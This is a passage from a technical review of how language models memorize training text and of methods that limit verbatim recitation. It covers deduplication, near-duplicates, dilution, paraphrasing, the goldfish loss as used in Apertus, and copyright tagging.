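These tests used no prompts, however, and deduplication helped less when Carlini and colleagues gave the same family of models the opening of a training passage. Removing exact repeats lowered the share memorized from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, but made no difference for passages with more than about 100 copies. The researchers suspect that the deduplication missed many slightly different copies of the most repeated texts.

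Deduplication also can't prevent the repetition that comes from training on the same dataset several times. In one of Kandpal and colleagues' models, doubling the number of passes over the data roughly tripled the rate of recitation, whether a string had one copy or many. Both deduplicated models in the table above also copied more after the second pass.

Later models trained on deduplicated data seem to memorize much less, but deduplication may be only part of the reason. Carlini and colleagues found that Meta's OPT model with 66 billion parameters had memorized a smaller share of a large public dataset than a GPT-Neo model with 125 million. Meta had deduplicated its data, but it had also left out parts of that dataset and added other sources.

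### How altered copies add up

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much a near-duplicate contributes to memorization. They generated 100-token passages and flipped a coin for each one to decide whether to add it, along with several altered copies, to the data for further training an existing model. They then tested how well the model's probabilities distinguished the passages used in training from the rest.

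They then repeated the experiment with different numbers of exact copies to find how many gave the same result. They call the resulting measure the exact duplicate equivalent, or ρ. If ten altered copies strengthen a model's memory of a passage as much as six exact copies would, ρ is 0.6. The results below are for GPT-Neo 1.3B.

| Change to the 100-token passage | ρ |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between 20-token blocks | 0.83 |
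| Ten random tokens inserted between 20-token blocks | 0.70 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Shilov and colleagues report that a near-duplicate can contribute up to 0.8 as much to memorization as an exact copy. That figure is near the top of the range and applies to very light changes. When they replaced a tenth of the tokens, this fraction, ρ, was between 0.60 and 0.65 across four models from different developers. Two such copies still make a model memorize a passage more strongly than one exact copy does.

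The model seems to store the wording rather than the meaning. Copies with 15 tokens replaced at random had a ρ of 0.43, higher than any of the paraphrases, even though the replacements turned parts of the passage into nonsense. Among the paraphrases, ρ rose with the number of word sequences kept from the original. This is encouraging for teaching the content alone, since a text with the same meaning in different words adds much less to the model's memory of the original.

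Shilov and colleagues gave extra training to existing models with only one to three billion parameters, so larger models might store more of the meaning. Their measure also detects traces of passages that the model may be unable to recite. But when they tried to extract the passages, near-duplicates increased the risk to a similar extent.

Near-duplicates are also very common, even in SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token dataset whose creators removed about half of the original data as duplicate documents. Shilov and colleagues chose 100 passages that each still had about 1,000 exact copies in the dataset. They searched 5% of it for altered versions and estimated by extrapolation that each passage had, on average, about 4,000 near-duplicates within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Some came from Wikipedia articles on French communes, which follow the same template and differ in little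 more than the name and a few figures.

Deleting exact repeats of 50 tokens would remove many of these copies, but would still leave about 2,500 per passage that differ from it by 20 edits or fewer. For example, changing two tokens in a 100-token copy, a third and two-thirds of the way through, leaves no unbroken match longer than 33 tokens, so the search would miss it. A developer could search for repeats of 20 tokens instead, but would then delete much more useful text and leave gaps in many documents.

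### Why famous works are hard to deduplicate

A developer can easily limit a dataset to one complete copy of a novel, but the novel's sentences will still appear in reviews, school essays, fan sites and lists of quotations. MinHash will almost never catch these quotations because it compares whole documents. A web page that quotes 200 words from a 77,000-word novel shares less than 0.3% of the novel's phrases. The search for exact repeats would find that quotation if it were accurate, but it ignores anything shorter than 50 tokens (about 37 words), and most quotations that people remember are shorter.

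Older works also exist in many editions. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (Neel and Chang, 2023) gives the first act of *Hamlet* as an example of a text that may appear many times in a training set. Editors of Shakespeare modernize the spelling and punctuation differently, which breaks up exact matches between editions. Some editions also place notes between the lines. Shilov and colleagues similarly inserted random tokens between blocks of text, which barely reduced memorization of the passage.

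This explanation fits two earlier results. Models could still complete many passages after Liu and colleagues had removed every exact copy, and the *Hubble* models memorized popular and obscure books almost equally once other copies were gone. But the evidence is indirect, since neither experiment followed one famous work through deduplication to measure how much of its memorization came from quotations and how much from other editions.

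### Diluting a text or showing it early

A developer who can't remove every copy of a text can still adjust what share of the training data it makes up and when the model sees it. Wei and colleagues designed *Hubble* to test both. They trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The models in each pair differed only in whether their data included a set of extra texts, including passages from books and Wikipedia, invented biographies, and questions from standard tests.

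Wei and colleagues randomly chose how many copies of each text to put in the training data, from 0 to 256. They first removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the texts, so that they would know the true number of copies. Because of the random assignment, texts with 16 copies were inherently no easier to guess, on average, than texts with none. Any difference in how well the model recalled them therefore came from the number of copies.

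The same number of copies has less effect in a larger dataset. Sixteen copies is one copy per 6 billion tokens in the 100-billion-token dataset, but one per 31 billion in the 500-billion-token dataset. Wei and colleagues therefore advise developers to dilute sensitive text by adding other data. However, their 8-billion-parameter models needed fewer copies to memorize a text than their 1-billion-parameter models did, so a developer who enlarges both the model and the dataset may lose some of the benefit.

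They also advise putting sensitive text early in training, so that the model has time to forget it. They tested this only on models with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of training data, and larger models may forget less.

The results also depend on how memorization is tested. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on four copies of a Wikipedia passage made the passage measurably more predictable to the model, but verbatim reproduction increased only at 16 copies. In another test, Wei and colleagues inserted one of two sentences with the same meaning into the training data and checked which one the model rated as more probable. After as few as four copies, models began to favour the version they were trained on. If a developer finds no verbatim reproduction after dilution, the model may therefore still have partly learned the wording.

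Dilution and early placement are both poorly suited to removing a text's wording while keeping its content. Wei and colleagues' measures of memorization included recalling facts from the biographies and answering trivia questions, and dilution lowered scores on nearly all of them. Early placement probably has the same drawback, because a model that has forgotten a text has usually forgotten its content too. Wei and colleagues count this as an advantage because they want models to forget private information, but a developer that has paid to use a publisher's archive would lose content it wanted the model to learn.

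### Training on paraphrases

Rewording a text before training is more promising than deduplication, because it repeats the content without repeating the sentences. The best evidence that this helps a model learn comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies, in which the model could reliably answer questions about people only after seeing their facts in several wordings. Deduplication cannot provide this variety, because it leaves one copy of the text, and a model trained on that copy many times still sees the facts in only one wording.

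Wei and colleagues tested the idea in full pretraining runs, using GPT-4.1 mini to reword their invented biographies and some questions from MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects. The biography results agreed with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding. After training on exact copies, the 8-billion-parameter model could supply nearly every missing detail when given the rest of a biography. It did far worse when given only a name, and paraphrases helped in that case.

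However, models trained on reworded MMLU questions, with their answers, still failed to answer the originals. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models had too few examples to learn anything general. Paraphrasing may therefore work better for simple facts about a person, which a model can associate with a name, than for the reasoning needed in an exam.

Whether rewording prevents recitation depends on how thorough it is. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's paraphrases kept on average 73% of the original tokens and 29% of the four-token sequences, whereas Llama 3 8B's kept 37% and 8%. By their measure, about three of GPT-4o's paraphrases strengthened the model's memory of the original as much as one exact copy, compared with about eight of Llama's. If the effect adds up, ten paraphrases as light as GPT-4o's would have the same effect as three or four exact copies. Training on many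 light paraphrases could therefore make recitation more likely, so developers should first check how much of the original wording is left.

Those figures come from models that had also seen the original passage. A model trained only on rewritten versions would have to piece the original together from fragments, so it should recite much less, but Shilov and colleagues did not test this. Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrases but tested them on biographical details and exam questions. A direct test would be to train one model on a set of books and another on paraphrases of them, for the same number of passes, then prompt both with the books' opening lines and ask them the same questions about the plot.

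Even if such a test went well, rewording would only change the copy that the developer controls. Quotations from a famous book would remain verbatim in the rest of the training data unless the developer reworded those too.

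## Leaving tokens out of the training loss: the goldfish loss

Deduplication and rewording change the training data, but neither can deal with every quotation from a famous book. The goldfish loss leaves the data unchanged and omits some tokens from the loss calculation, so the model is never trained to predict them. Hans and colleagues omitted one in four tokens in their main experiments. In the recommended version, the words just before each token determine whether it is omitted, so the software skips mostly the same tokens wherever a passage appears, whether in the book itself or in a review that quotes it.

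### A loss with gaps

The method multiplies each term of the ordinary loss by one or zero:

Goldfish loss(θ) = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ), summed over i = 1 to N

G is the mask, a list with one entry for each token. The loss includes token i if Gᵢ is 1 and leaves it out if Gᵢ is 0, so the software does nothing to make a masked token more probable next time. The loss is still an average, because |G| is the number of tokens included. The software masks one token in k, which is 25% of them if k is 4.

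The masked tokens stay in the model's input. In the Harry Potter experiment, the mask covered "four" and "Drive" in the Dursleys' address. The model was never trained to predict either word, but it had both as context when it learned to predict the words after them. It therefore trained on complete English sentences, whereas deleting the words would have left gaps.

When the model writes the passage, it has no original to read from. It was never trained to predict the masked token after "of number", so it has to guess from what it knows about English and house numbers. If it writes "seven", the text no longer matches the book, and the model has to make every later prediction from a context it never saw in training.

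The effect on exact recitation follows from the earlier p^n calculation. Suppose the model gives each trained token a probability p and each masked token a lower probability q. The chance of n correct tokens in a row is then:

P = p^(n − n/k) × q^(n/k)

Hans and colleagues calculate that masking every third token, with p = 0.999 and q = 0.95, lowers the chance of reproducing 256 tokens from 77.4% to 1.06%. The chance of reproducing 16 tokens is still 75%. The table also gives results from the same formula for a less predictable text (q = 0.5) and a mask that covers far fewer tokens.

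| Tokens in a row | No mask | 1 in 3 masked, q = 0.95 | 1 in 3 masked, q = 0.5 | 1 in 50 masked, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.4% | 75.3% | 2.5% | 78.9% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 41.1% | 0.0009% | 47.6% |
| 256 | 77.4% | 1.06% | practically 0 | 2.2% |

A q of 0.95 is realistic for a software licence, where almost any model can guess the next word. In a novel, many words are much harder to guess, so the same mask protects the text better. A light mask breaks up long recitations but leaves many short quotations intact. With one token in 50 masked, about 36% of 50-token stretches contain no masked token.

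The formula covers only exact copies. If a model wrote "seven" for "four" and then continued word for word, no exact-match test would count its output as a copy, even though it had reproduced nearly the whole book. Experiments can check whether models do this by using a similarity score such as Rouge-L. A model trained with one token in 50 masked would score about 0.98 if it got only those tokens wrong.

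### Masking every copy alike

The simplest mask, which Hans and colleagues call static, leaves every kth token out of the loss, counting from the start of the training sequence. It can fail when the same passage appears at different positions in different sequences. If a news story begins 200 tokens into one sequence and 203 tokens into another, a static mask with k = 4 covers different tokens in each copy, and the model learns from one copy what the mask covered in the other.

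A mask chosen at random each time the text appears has the same weakness. With k = 4, a given token has only a 1 in 64 chance of being masked three times in a row, so after a few repetitions the model has trained on nearly every token.

Hans and colleagues therefore recommend a hashed mask. For each token, the software hashes the h tokens before it to a number between 0 and 1, and masks the token if the number is below 1/k. The same h tokens always give the same number, so the mask covers the same tokens in every copy of a passage, except possibly among the first h.

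The example below uses h = 3, k = 4, one token per word and invented hash values. One document contains "the old cat slept on the warm stone step", and another has "black" in place of "old".

| Word to predict | Number in the "old" copy | Number in the "black" copy |
|---|---|---|
| slept | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| on | 0.17 (masked) | 0.54 |
| the | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| warm | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| stone | 0.09 (masked) | 0.09 (masked) |
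| step | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The changed word alters the numbers for "slept" and "on" because it is among the three words before each. The model can therefore learn "on" from the second document. From "the" onwards, the three preceding words are the same in both copies, so the mask is also the same, and "stone" stays masked however many copies the training data contains.

If h is too small, the mask interferes with learning ordinary knowledge. Hans and colleagues give the example of "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power". With h = 7, the seven words before "Power" might give a low number, and the model would then never be trained to finish the name. Shorter sequences of words recur more often in unrelated texts, so a smaller h means the mask disrupts a larger number of common phrases.

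If h is too large, the first tokens of a document have too few tokens before them to fill the window, so their hash is not properly defined. A long window also makes the mask fragile, because changing one token alters the hashes for the next h positions. Hans and colleagues suggest h = 13, since runs of 13 tokens are rare enough that other researchers treat a shared run as a sign that test questions have leaked into training data. They also advise normalizing the text before hashing, so that an invisible difference such as a non-breaking space does not change the mask.

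The goldfish loss paper's own comparison only weakly supports masking the same tokens each time a passage appears. With the same k, models trained with random masks had only slightly worse memorization scores than those trained with consistent masks, even though each passage appeared 50 times. Stronger evidence came later from a much larger model, which recited texts whose copies had received different masks.

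### The original experiments

Hans and colleagues first tested conditions that almost force a model to memorize, training Llama 2 7B further for 100 passes over just 100 Wikipedia articles of about 2,000 tokens each. The model memorized 84 of the articles word for word after ordinary training and none after goldfish training with k = 4. The goldfish-trained model did retain some of the wording, since the scattered sequences its output shared with the originals were roughly twice as long as those from a model that had never seen the articles.

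They also trained models of 1.1 billion parameters from scratch under more normal conditions. The training data was 20 billion tokens, mostly web text, with 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each at random points. When k was 3 or 4, the Rouge-L scores for these passages mostly overlapped with those of a control model that had not trained on them, but the models reproduced more of the text when fewer tokens were masked.

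To check that the masked tokens were responsible, the researchers recorded where each output first departed from the original.

| Tokens masked | First departure at a masked token, static mask | Hashed mask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 94.1% | 77.6% |
| 1 in 4 | 92.5% | 81.4% |
| 1 in 8 | 61.7% | 74.3% |
| 1 in 32 | 73.7% | 50.0% |
| 1 in 128 | 51.1% | 40.8% |

In the last row, the mask covers less than 1% of the text, but 41 to 51% of the departures occur at masked tokens, so the mechanism works as intended. Many outputs, however, departed from the text at tokens the model had been trained to predict. In the Harry Potter example, the goldfish model left Rowling's text at "very", which was not masked. Some of these departures may be the errors of a model that had not fully memorized the passage.

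### What masking costs

A goldfish model learns from fewer tokens than it reads, so it learns a little more slowly. The relation is simple:

tokens that count = (1 − 1/k) × tokens read

With k = 4, a model has to process 26.7 billion tokens to compute the loss on 20 billion. When goldfish models got this extra text, through either more training steps or larger batches, they predicted new text about as well as ordinary models. Processing a third more text takes a lot of extra compute in a large training run, but with k = 50 the increase is only about 2%. Hans and colleagues also suggest using the mask only on high-risk sources or late in training, which would reduce the extra processing further.

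The goldfish loss seems to preserve models' general abilities. On a standard set of tests, the 1.1-billion-parameter models showed no systematic difference between the goldfish loss, the ordinary loss and the control. The fluency of their writing also barely changed.

Whether the model still knows the masked text matters more here, but there is less evidence about that. The best evidence is the earlier comparison of meaning, in which the goldfish model scored much closer to the ordinary model than to one that had never seen the text. Overlap in single words and word pairs followed the same pattern. Hans and colleagues conclude that goldfish models may still produce paraphrases of their training data. Such paraphrases would leak information that a developer wants to keep private, but they are close to the goal if the developer wants a model to learn from a book without quoting it.

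The mask can also remove facts from the training loss. If a book gives a character's house number only once and the mask covers it, the model is never trained to predict that number, even over a hundred passes through the book. For a one-token fact that appears in a single wording, the chance of this is 1 in k. A fact that appears in several wordings is much less likely to be lost, because the mask depends on a hash of the preceding words, which differ between wordings. Goldfish training should therefore combine well with paraphrasing, since paraphrases would supply the missing fact while the mask protected the original wording. Hans and colleagues did not test that combination.

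### Attempts to get around the mask

An attacker can still identify some of the texts a goldfish model was trained on. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a text tries to determine whether it was in the training data. The simplest attack checks how low the model's loss on the text is. Hans and colleagues tried it on 2,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 2,000 from outside it, allowing one false alarm per thousand outside passages. It identified 97.6% of the training passages for the ordinary model but only 8.5% for the goldfish model with k = 4.

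A more accurate attack also considers how much a compression program can shrink the text, to distinguish passages in the training data from ones that are merely simple. It identified 88.5% of the training passages even with k = 4. This is unsurprising, since the loss still included three-quarters of the tokens in each passage. A publisher could use such a test as evidence that a developer trained a model on its archive, even if the model never quotes a line.

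An attacker can also try to fill the gaps with beam search, which can keep a correct guess at a masked token even when it isn't the model's first choice. Hans and colleagues ran a search that tracked 30 continuations at once. The model with k = 3 still resisted extraction, but as fewer tokens were masked, the search's advantage over ordinary prompting grew. The attacker needs the opening of the passage and control over how the model picks its tokens, which anyone who downloads the model has.

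Hans and colleagues say their method comes with no guarantee, unlike differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one document can affect a model.

### Larger models

Larger models memorize more easily, so results from models of 1 and 7 billion parameters may not carry over to them. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), Singh, Singhania and colleagues, most of whom had also worked on the goldfish loss, describe what they call catastrophic memorization, in which a model is large enough to memorize training data in a single pass. Their study included fine-tuning a model with 405 billion parameters, and they present a way to prevent the problem. If one pass is enough, deduplication cannot help, because the model can memorize a text from a single copy. A developer would need a method that changes what the model learns from that copy.

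Xu and colleagues observed the same trend at a smaller scale. With ordinary training on 83 billion tokens, substantial recitation began after about 64 copies of a text in their 1-billion-parameter model, 32 copies in the 3-billion one and 16 in the 8-billion one. Extrapolating from these results, they suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might need only two or three copies. Extrapolating that far from three models is uncertain, but it shows why developers of large models might want protection even for rare texts.

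They then trained the same three sizes with k = 50 and h = 50, after tuning both values on models trained only on books. This masked 2% of tokens, a much smaller share than Hans and colleagues had masked. They prompted each model with 50 tokens from the start of a book segment and compared the next 500 tokens it generated with the original.

After training on 128 copies, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model had a Rouge-L score above 0.95 for most segments, while the goldfish model stayed below 0.4. This is good evidence that the goldfish model wasn't just getting the masked tokens wrong and reciting the rest, since it would then have scored close to 1. But unrelated texts score about 0.18, so it may still have kept some of the wording. Its scores also rose slightly with more copies, and the rise was clearer in larger models.

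The light mask did no visible harm. The 8-billion-parameter goldfish model scored higher than its ordinary counterpart on nearly every general test, which Xu and colleagues call an exciting result. However, the differences are small, and none of the tests covered the books. Some of the tests also could not have detected a loss of knowledge. On MMLU, a set of four-option school and professional questions, the two models scored 27.0% and 24.5%, while guessing gives 25%.

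### Apertus: 15 trillion tokens

The goldfish loss was also used to train Apertus, a full-scale family of open models developed mainly by the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. In *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report training versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, again with k = 50 and h = 50. They left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, and used the goldfish loss to limit recitation of the remaining text.

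To test it, they added passages from public-domain books to the training data up to 128 times each, as stand-ins for copyrighted works. They gave the base models between 50 and 5,000 tokens of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens each model generated with the original. Neither model's output was noticeably closer to the original than unrelated text was, regardless of the number of copies or the prompt length. The figures below are for the 70-billion-parameter model with 500-token prompts.

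| Copies in training | Rouge-L, most likely token | Rouge-L, random sampling | Longest unbroken match, most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.178 | 0.175 | 1.0% of the passage |
| 8 | 0.183 | 0.175 | 1.0% |
| 32 | 0.185 | 0.180 | 1.1% |
| 128 | 0.188 | 0.180 | 1.3% |

The researchers included random sampling because low scores can also come from bad writing. When the model always took the most likely token, it tended to repeat itself, using less than 60% as many different tokens as the real books did. With random sampling, its vocabulary was nearly as varied as the books' and the scores stayed just as low, so poor output does not explain the result.

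The mask may not fully explain it either. The longest unbroken match averaged only five to seven tokens, while masked tokens are 50 apart on average. A model that had memorized the text between the gaps should have produced much longer runs, so Apertus seems to have barely memorized most of these passages. One likely reason is dilution, which also reduced memorization in the *Hubble* models. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, a passage with 128 copies appeared once per 650 million tokens of training data. In Apertus, even the most concentrated passages appeared about once per 23 billion tokens.

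Training a second Apertus with the ordinary loss would show how much the mask contributed, but it would double the cost. Hernández-Cano and colleagues instead point to paired models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on 83 billion tokens. Those pairs are better evidence than Apertus that the goldfish loss works. Apertus shows that a developer can use the method in a production run and get a competitive model that rarely reproduces its training text verbatim.

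### The passages that Apertus could recite

Of the 10,672 book passages, 22 had a Rouge-L score of 0.7 or more, all from canonical works such as Keats's poems, Shakespeare's plays, the US Constitution and the Bible. The training data already contained many other copies of these works, and the mask had not covered the same tokens in each.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues trace this to two small differences between copies, either of which changes the hash. Each line break is a token, and the inserted books had one about every 21.5 tokens, while websites break the same text in other places. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can also divide a word differently depending on the spaces before it.

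With h = 50, such differences defeat the masking. A 50-token window in one of the inserted books always contains at least two line breaks, so a web page with different line lengths will almost never produce the same windows, and the two copies' masks will be practically unrelated. If the software masks 2% of tokens independently in each copy, the second copy leaves unmasked 98% of the tokens that were masked in the first. In the experiments on mosaic memory, models readily combined such slightly different copies.

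Hans and colleagues anticipated this weakness and advised developers to normalize text before hashing, but the published Apertus algorithm hashes the tokens directly. Ignoring line breaks and extra spaces would probably have given many of these copies the same mask, but it would not have helped with copies that differ in wording, such as editions of Shakespeare with modernized spelling. A shorter window would make the masks match again sooner after each difference, but it would also mask more ordinary phrases.

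The same algorithm leaves the first 49 tokens of every sequence unmasked, because they have no full window before them. A short poem or a postal address at the start of a sequence could therefore go unprotected. Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted several tests for later study, including random strings placed after different openings to defeat the hash. They also added documents about 100 fictional events, repeating some up to 1,000 times and holding others back. Questions about those events could show directly whether Apertus learned the content of texts it cannot recite.

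The 22 passages are only about 0.2% of the total, and all come from works that anyone may copy. The pattern is still a concern for copyright, because the mask works best on texts that appear in one consistent form, and the texts most at risk of recitation, such as modern bestsellers, tend to circulate in many formats and quotations. Hernández-Cano and colleagues also found high scores for tables, recipe lists and contents pages, which they attribute to learned templates and consider less risky.

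### When Apertus saw the text

One set of inserted passages was spread over the first 9 trillion tokens, and the other was placed between 9 and 12 trillion. Among the 5% of passages that the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models memorized best, those from the earlier set had higher scores. In some comparisons, the gap was 0.1 in Rouge-L, or about 50 more matching tokens out of 500.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues call this a potential primacy effect. It conflicts with the *Hubble* results, in which models forgot early texts and remembered late ones. It is also surprising because the later copies were packed into a third as many tokens, which should have strengthened the memory. They caution that the two sets may differ in how complex their texts are. The best-remembered passages may also include classics with many other copies in the data, in which case the result could depend on which classics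 landed in which set. For now, the effect is too uncertain to be a good reason to change the order of training.

The models also lacked the offset effect that Xu and colleagues had found in ordinary models. Recall of the best-remembered passages rose and fell slightly as the starting point moved, and the models reproduced different passages from different starting points. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suggest that leaving tokens out of the loss keeps the model from linking a long passage to its opening tokens. A developer who tests a goldfish model only from the start of each text could therefore miss passages that the model would reproduce if prompted from the middle.

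For the next version, Apertus 1.5, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) continued training the smaller original model on 4 trillion more tokens and the larger on 2 trillion, as reported in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*. They kept the goldfish loss with the same settings and extended its mask to the tokens that represent images and sound, which the models learned to predict in the first stage of the new training. They describe the loss as preventing verbatim memorization, but that claim is too strong given the 22 passages from the first version. Unchanged settings also would not fix the problem of differently formatted copies, and the new data included text extracted from PDF files, which often keeps the line breaks of the printed page.

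### Other changes to the loss and the training sequence

A developer can also choose which tokens to mask by their content. *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization* (Kosireddy and Lucas, 2025) tests this on personal information with a small language model. Researchers had suggested the idea before, but Kosireddy and Lucas knew of no thorough test. Masking every digit of a phone number means the model isn't trained to predict any of them, whereas a goldfish mask might cover only one. However, the developer has to find the sensitive tokens first, and the model loses their content along with the wording, so the method suits phone numbers but not a novel the model is supposed to know.

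Another option is to give every token some weight. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) describes a loss that uses statistics from the training data to give less weight to common words that carry little information. The model can learn from the whole sequence, including facts that the goldfish loss would permanently hide, but there are no gaps to interrupt a recitation. With enough repetition, a model could still learn a low-weight token.

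Xu and colleagues left the loss unchanged and instead replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each book segment with text from other books, because their models relied on the start of a training sequence to retrieve the rest. They prompted the models with passages from the part that remained. After training on 128 copies, the 8-billion-parameter model had a Rouge-L score of 0.18, compared with 0.97 when the segments were intact. Its scores on general tests stayed about the same, and its continuations were more coherent than those of ordinary models that failed to recall a passage.

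The model had still learned a good deal about the text that it did not produce when prompted. As the number of copies rose from 1 to 128, its uncertainty about the true continuation fell from the equivalent of choosing among 82 equally likely tokens to choosing among fewer than four. Xu and colleagues tested only the most likely continuation, so a stronger search might recover more of the text. Llama 3.1 70B's recall of *1984* also suggests that larger models may not depend on the start of a sequence in the same way.

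## Tagging licensed text so that copying can be switched off

The goldfish loss treats copyrighted text and freely copyable text alike. A developer who knows which texts are under copyright could single those out instead. The bluntest way is to leave them out of training. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) examined what happens when developers respect robots.txt, the file in which website owners list what crawlers should not collect. The resulting models memorized less copyrighted text and kept almost all of their general knowledge, but they learned less of what the excluded text contained.

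Tagging might avoid that loss. The developer trains on the protected text but marks it with a special token, the tag. If the model learns to associate the tag with the text, software can later use the tag to keep the model from reciting it.

### Conditional training

Researchers had steered language models with tags for years before *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tags could let a model pretrain on undesirable text without imitating it. The researchers wanted models to avoid producing offensive language, personal data and badly formatted Python code.

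They first split each document into sentences, or into lines for code, and had a program score every piece. A classifier estimated how likely a sentence was to be toxic. A detector counted names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details, and a style checker counted formatting errors. Pieces that scored well enough got a "good" tag in front of them, and the rest got a "bad" tag. The model then trained on everything, tags included:

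Loss(θ) = −log P(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₘ, xₘ; θ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th piece of the document and cᵢ is its tag. Because the loss includes the tags, the model learns what kind of text follows each tag and which tag to expect after the text so far. To get clean output, the software puts a "good" tag at the start and lets the model continue.

Korbak and colleagues trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens and scored 4,096 texts from each. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after training with tags, about a thirteenth as high. The tagged model was also slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage. Filtering out low-scoring documents reduced undesirable output too, but on personal data and code it reduced general ability more than tagging did. Tagging worked less well on code, where filtering produced fewer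 style errors and the tagged model solved fewer programming problems than the ordinary one.

Tagging individual sentences or lines worked much better than using one tag per document, and tags worked better the earlier they appeared in training. On personal data, the model that saw tags throughout training scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for a model that saw them only in the second half.

Undesirable output was still possible with the tags. When another language model spent ten rounds searching for prompts that would elicit it, the scores kept rising without levelling off.

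These results are weak evidence about verbatim copying. The personal-data score counts every phone number the detector finds, whether the model invented it or memorized it. A model can learn to recognize toxicity in text it has never seen because the toxicity is visible in the sentence itself, but copyright depends on facts that aren't, such as who wrote the text, when they died and what licence they gave.

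### Labels for where a text came from

Later work suggests that labelling training data need not make a model worse and can speed up learning. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025), each training document began with the domain name of its website, such as en.wikipedia.org. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. Replacing the domain names with random strings worked just as well, so the labels seem to help by marking which documents share a source.

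Gao and colleagues found that a model trained only on labelled documents did badly without labels, averaging 50.3 on their tests against 55.7 for ordinary training. They fixed this by leaving the labels out for the last tenth of training. Copyright tags could cause the same problem, but a developer can't leave them off protected text, because that would teach the model to write the same text without tags. Untagged public-domain text would still give the model practice at working without them, but what it learned from tagged books might be harder to reach when no tag is present.

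They also left the labels out of the loss, because training on them slightly lowered test scores. A copyright tag has to be in the loss, since software can only act on a tag that the model has learned to predict. The drop in scores may be smaller for one recurring tag than for thousands of different web addresses, but that is a guess.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found another drawback in experiments on artificial languages. Models trained with labels were worse at working out a text's hidden properties from a short prompt, though they caught up when the prompt was longer.

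Labels may also strengthen memory. Gao and colleagues cite a finding by Allen-Zhu and Li that a model could store more from invented biographies when a special token marked them. This effect would help a model learn the content of a licensed archive, but nobody has checked whether it also makes the model remember the exact wording better.

### How a copyright tag would work

One proposal, which treats copying as a small-scale alignment problem, would adapt conditional training as follows:

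1. Add a single new token, the copyright tag, to the model's vocabulary.
2. Insert it at the start and end of every protected passage and at every sentence break in between. In code and poetry, use line breaks.
3. Pretrain the model on the tagged data, with the tag counting in the loss like any other token.

A model that memorizes a tagged passage also memorizes the tags, so if it recites the passage, it should produce a tag after every sentence. The developer can then use the tag in one of two ways.

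The easy option is for the software to set the tag's probability to zero before each token is chosen. The model then cannot produce the tag it has learned to put at the end of a sentence, and its recitation should diverge from the original text. According to the proposal, two or even three sentences might sometimes still be copied.

The compute-intensive option is to let the model write the tags, strip them out before the user sees the text, and use them to trigger a check for copying. Whenever a tag appears, the software looks up the surrounding text in an index of all the protected training data, such as the suffix array used for deduplication, and stops the output if it finds a match of perhaps 30 to 50 tokens. Checking everything a model writes this way takes a lot of compute. The proposal estimates that checking only tagged output would save 90 to 99% of it, depending on how often tags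 appear.

### An example with probabilities

Suppose a protected story contains the sentences "The old cat slept on the warm stone step. Rain had fallen before dawn." In training, a tag stood between them. The model has just written "step." and gives the tag a probability of 98%. Banning the tag shares out its probability among the other tokens in proportion to what they already had:

P(token, with the ban) = P(token) / (1 − P(tag))

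If the tag has a probability of 98%, every other token becomes 50 times as likely as before. The table uses invented numbers for two models that assign the tag the same probability.

| Next token | Model A | Model A, tag banned | Model B | Model B, tag banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright tag | 98% | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| "Rain" (the original) | 0.2% | 10% | 1.8% | 90% |
| "It" | 0.6% | 30% | 0.1% | 5% |
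| All others | 1.2% | 60% | 0.1% | 5% |

Model A usually starts a different sentence. Its chance of keeping to the original wording past three such breaks is 0.1³, or 0.1%. Model B's chance is 73%, and if the software always takes the most likely token, Model B never departs from the text. Banning the tag therefore works only if the original word has a small share of the remaining probability, and a confident prediction of the tag does not ensure that.

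Even these figures assume that each sentence break has an independent chance of stopping a recitation. Protected documents have a tag at every break and other documents have none, so a break without a tag is strong evidence that the text is free to copy. Once a recitation has continued past one break, the model may stop predicting tags, and banning them then has no effect. A user who pastes in a few untagged paragraphs of a book provides the same evidence from the start.

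Existing experiments support both outcomes. Even a light goldfish mask broke up recitation, but a goldfish model never learns the masked word in that passage, whereas a tagged model still learns "Rain" one position later. Shilov and colleagues' work on altered copies is less encouraging. Inserting a random token after every 20 tokens barely weakened a model's memory of the passage, and a tag after each sentence would interrupt the text about as often. However, a tag is regular and informative, unlike a random token, so it might be harder for a model to ignore.

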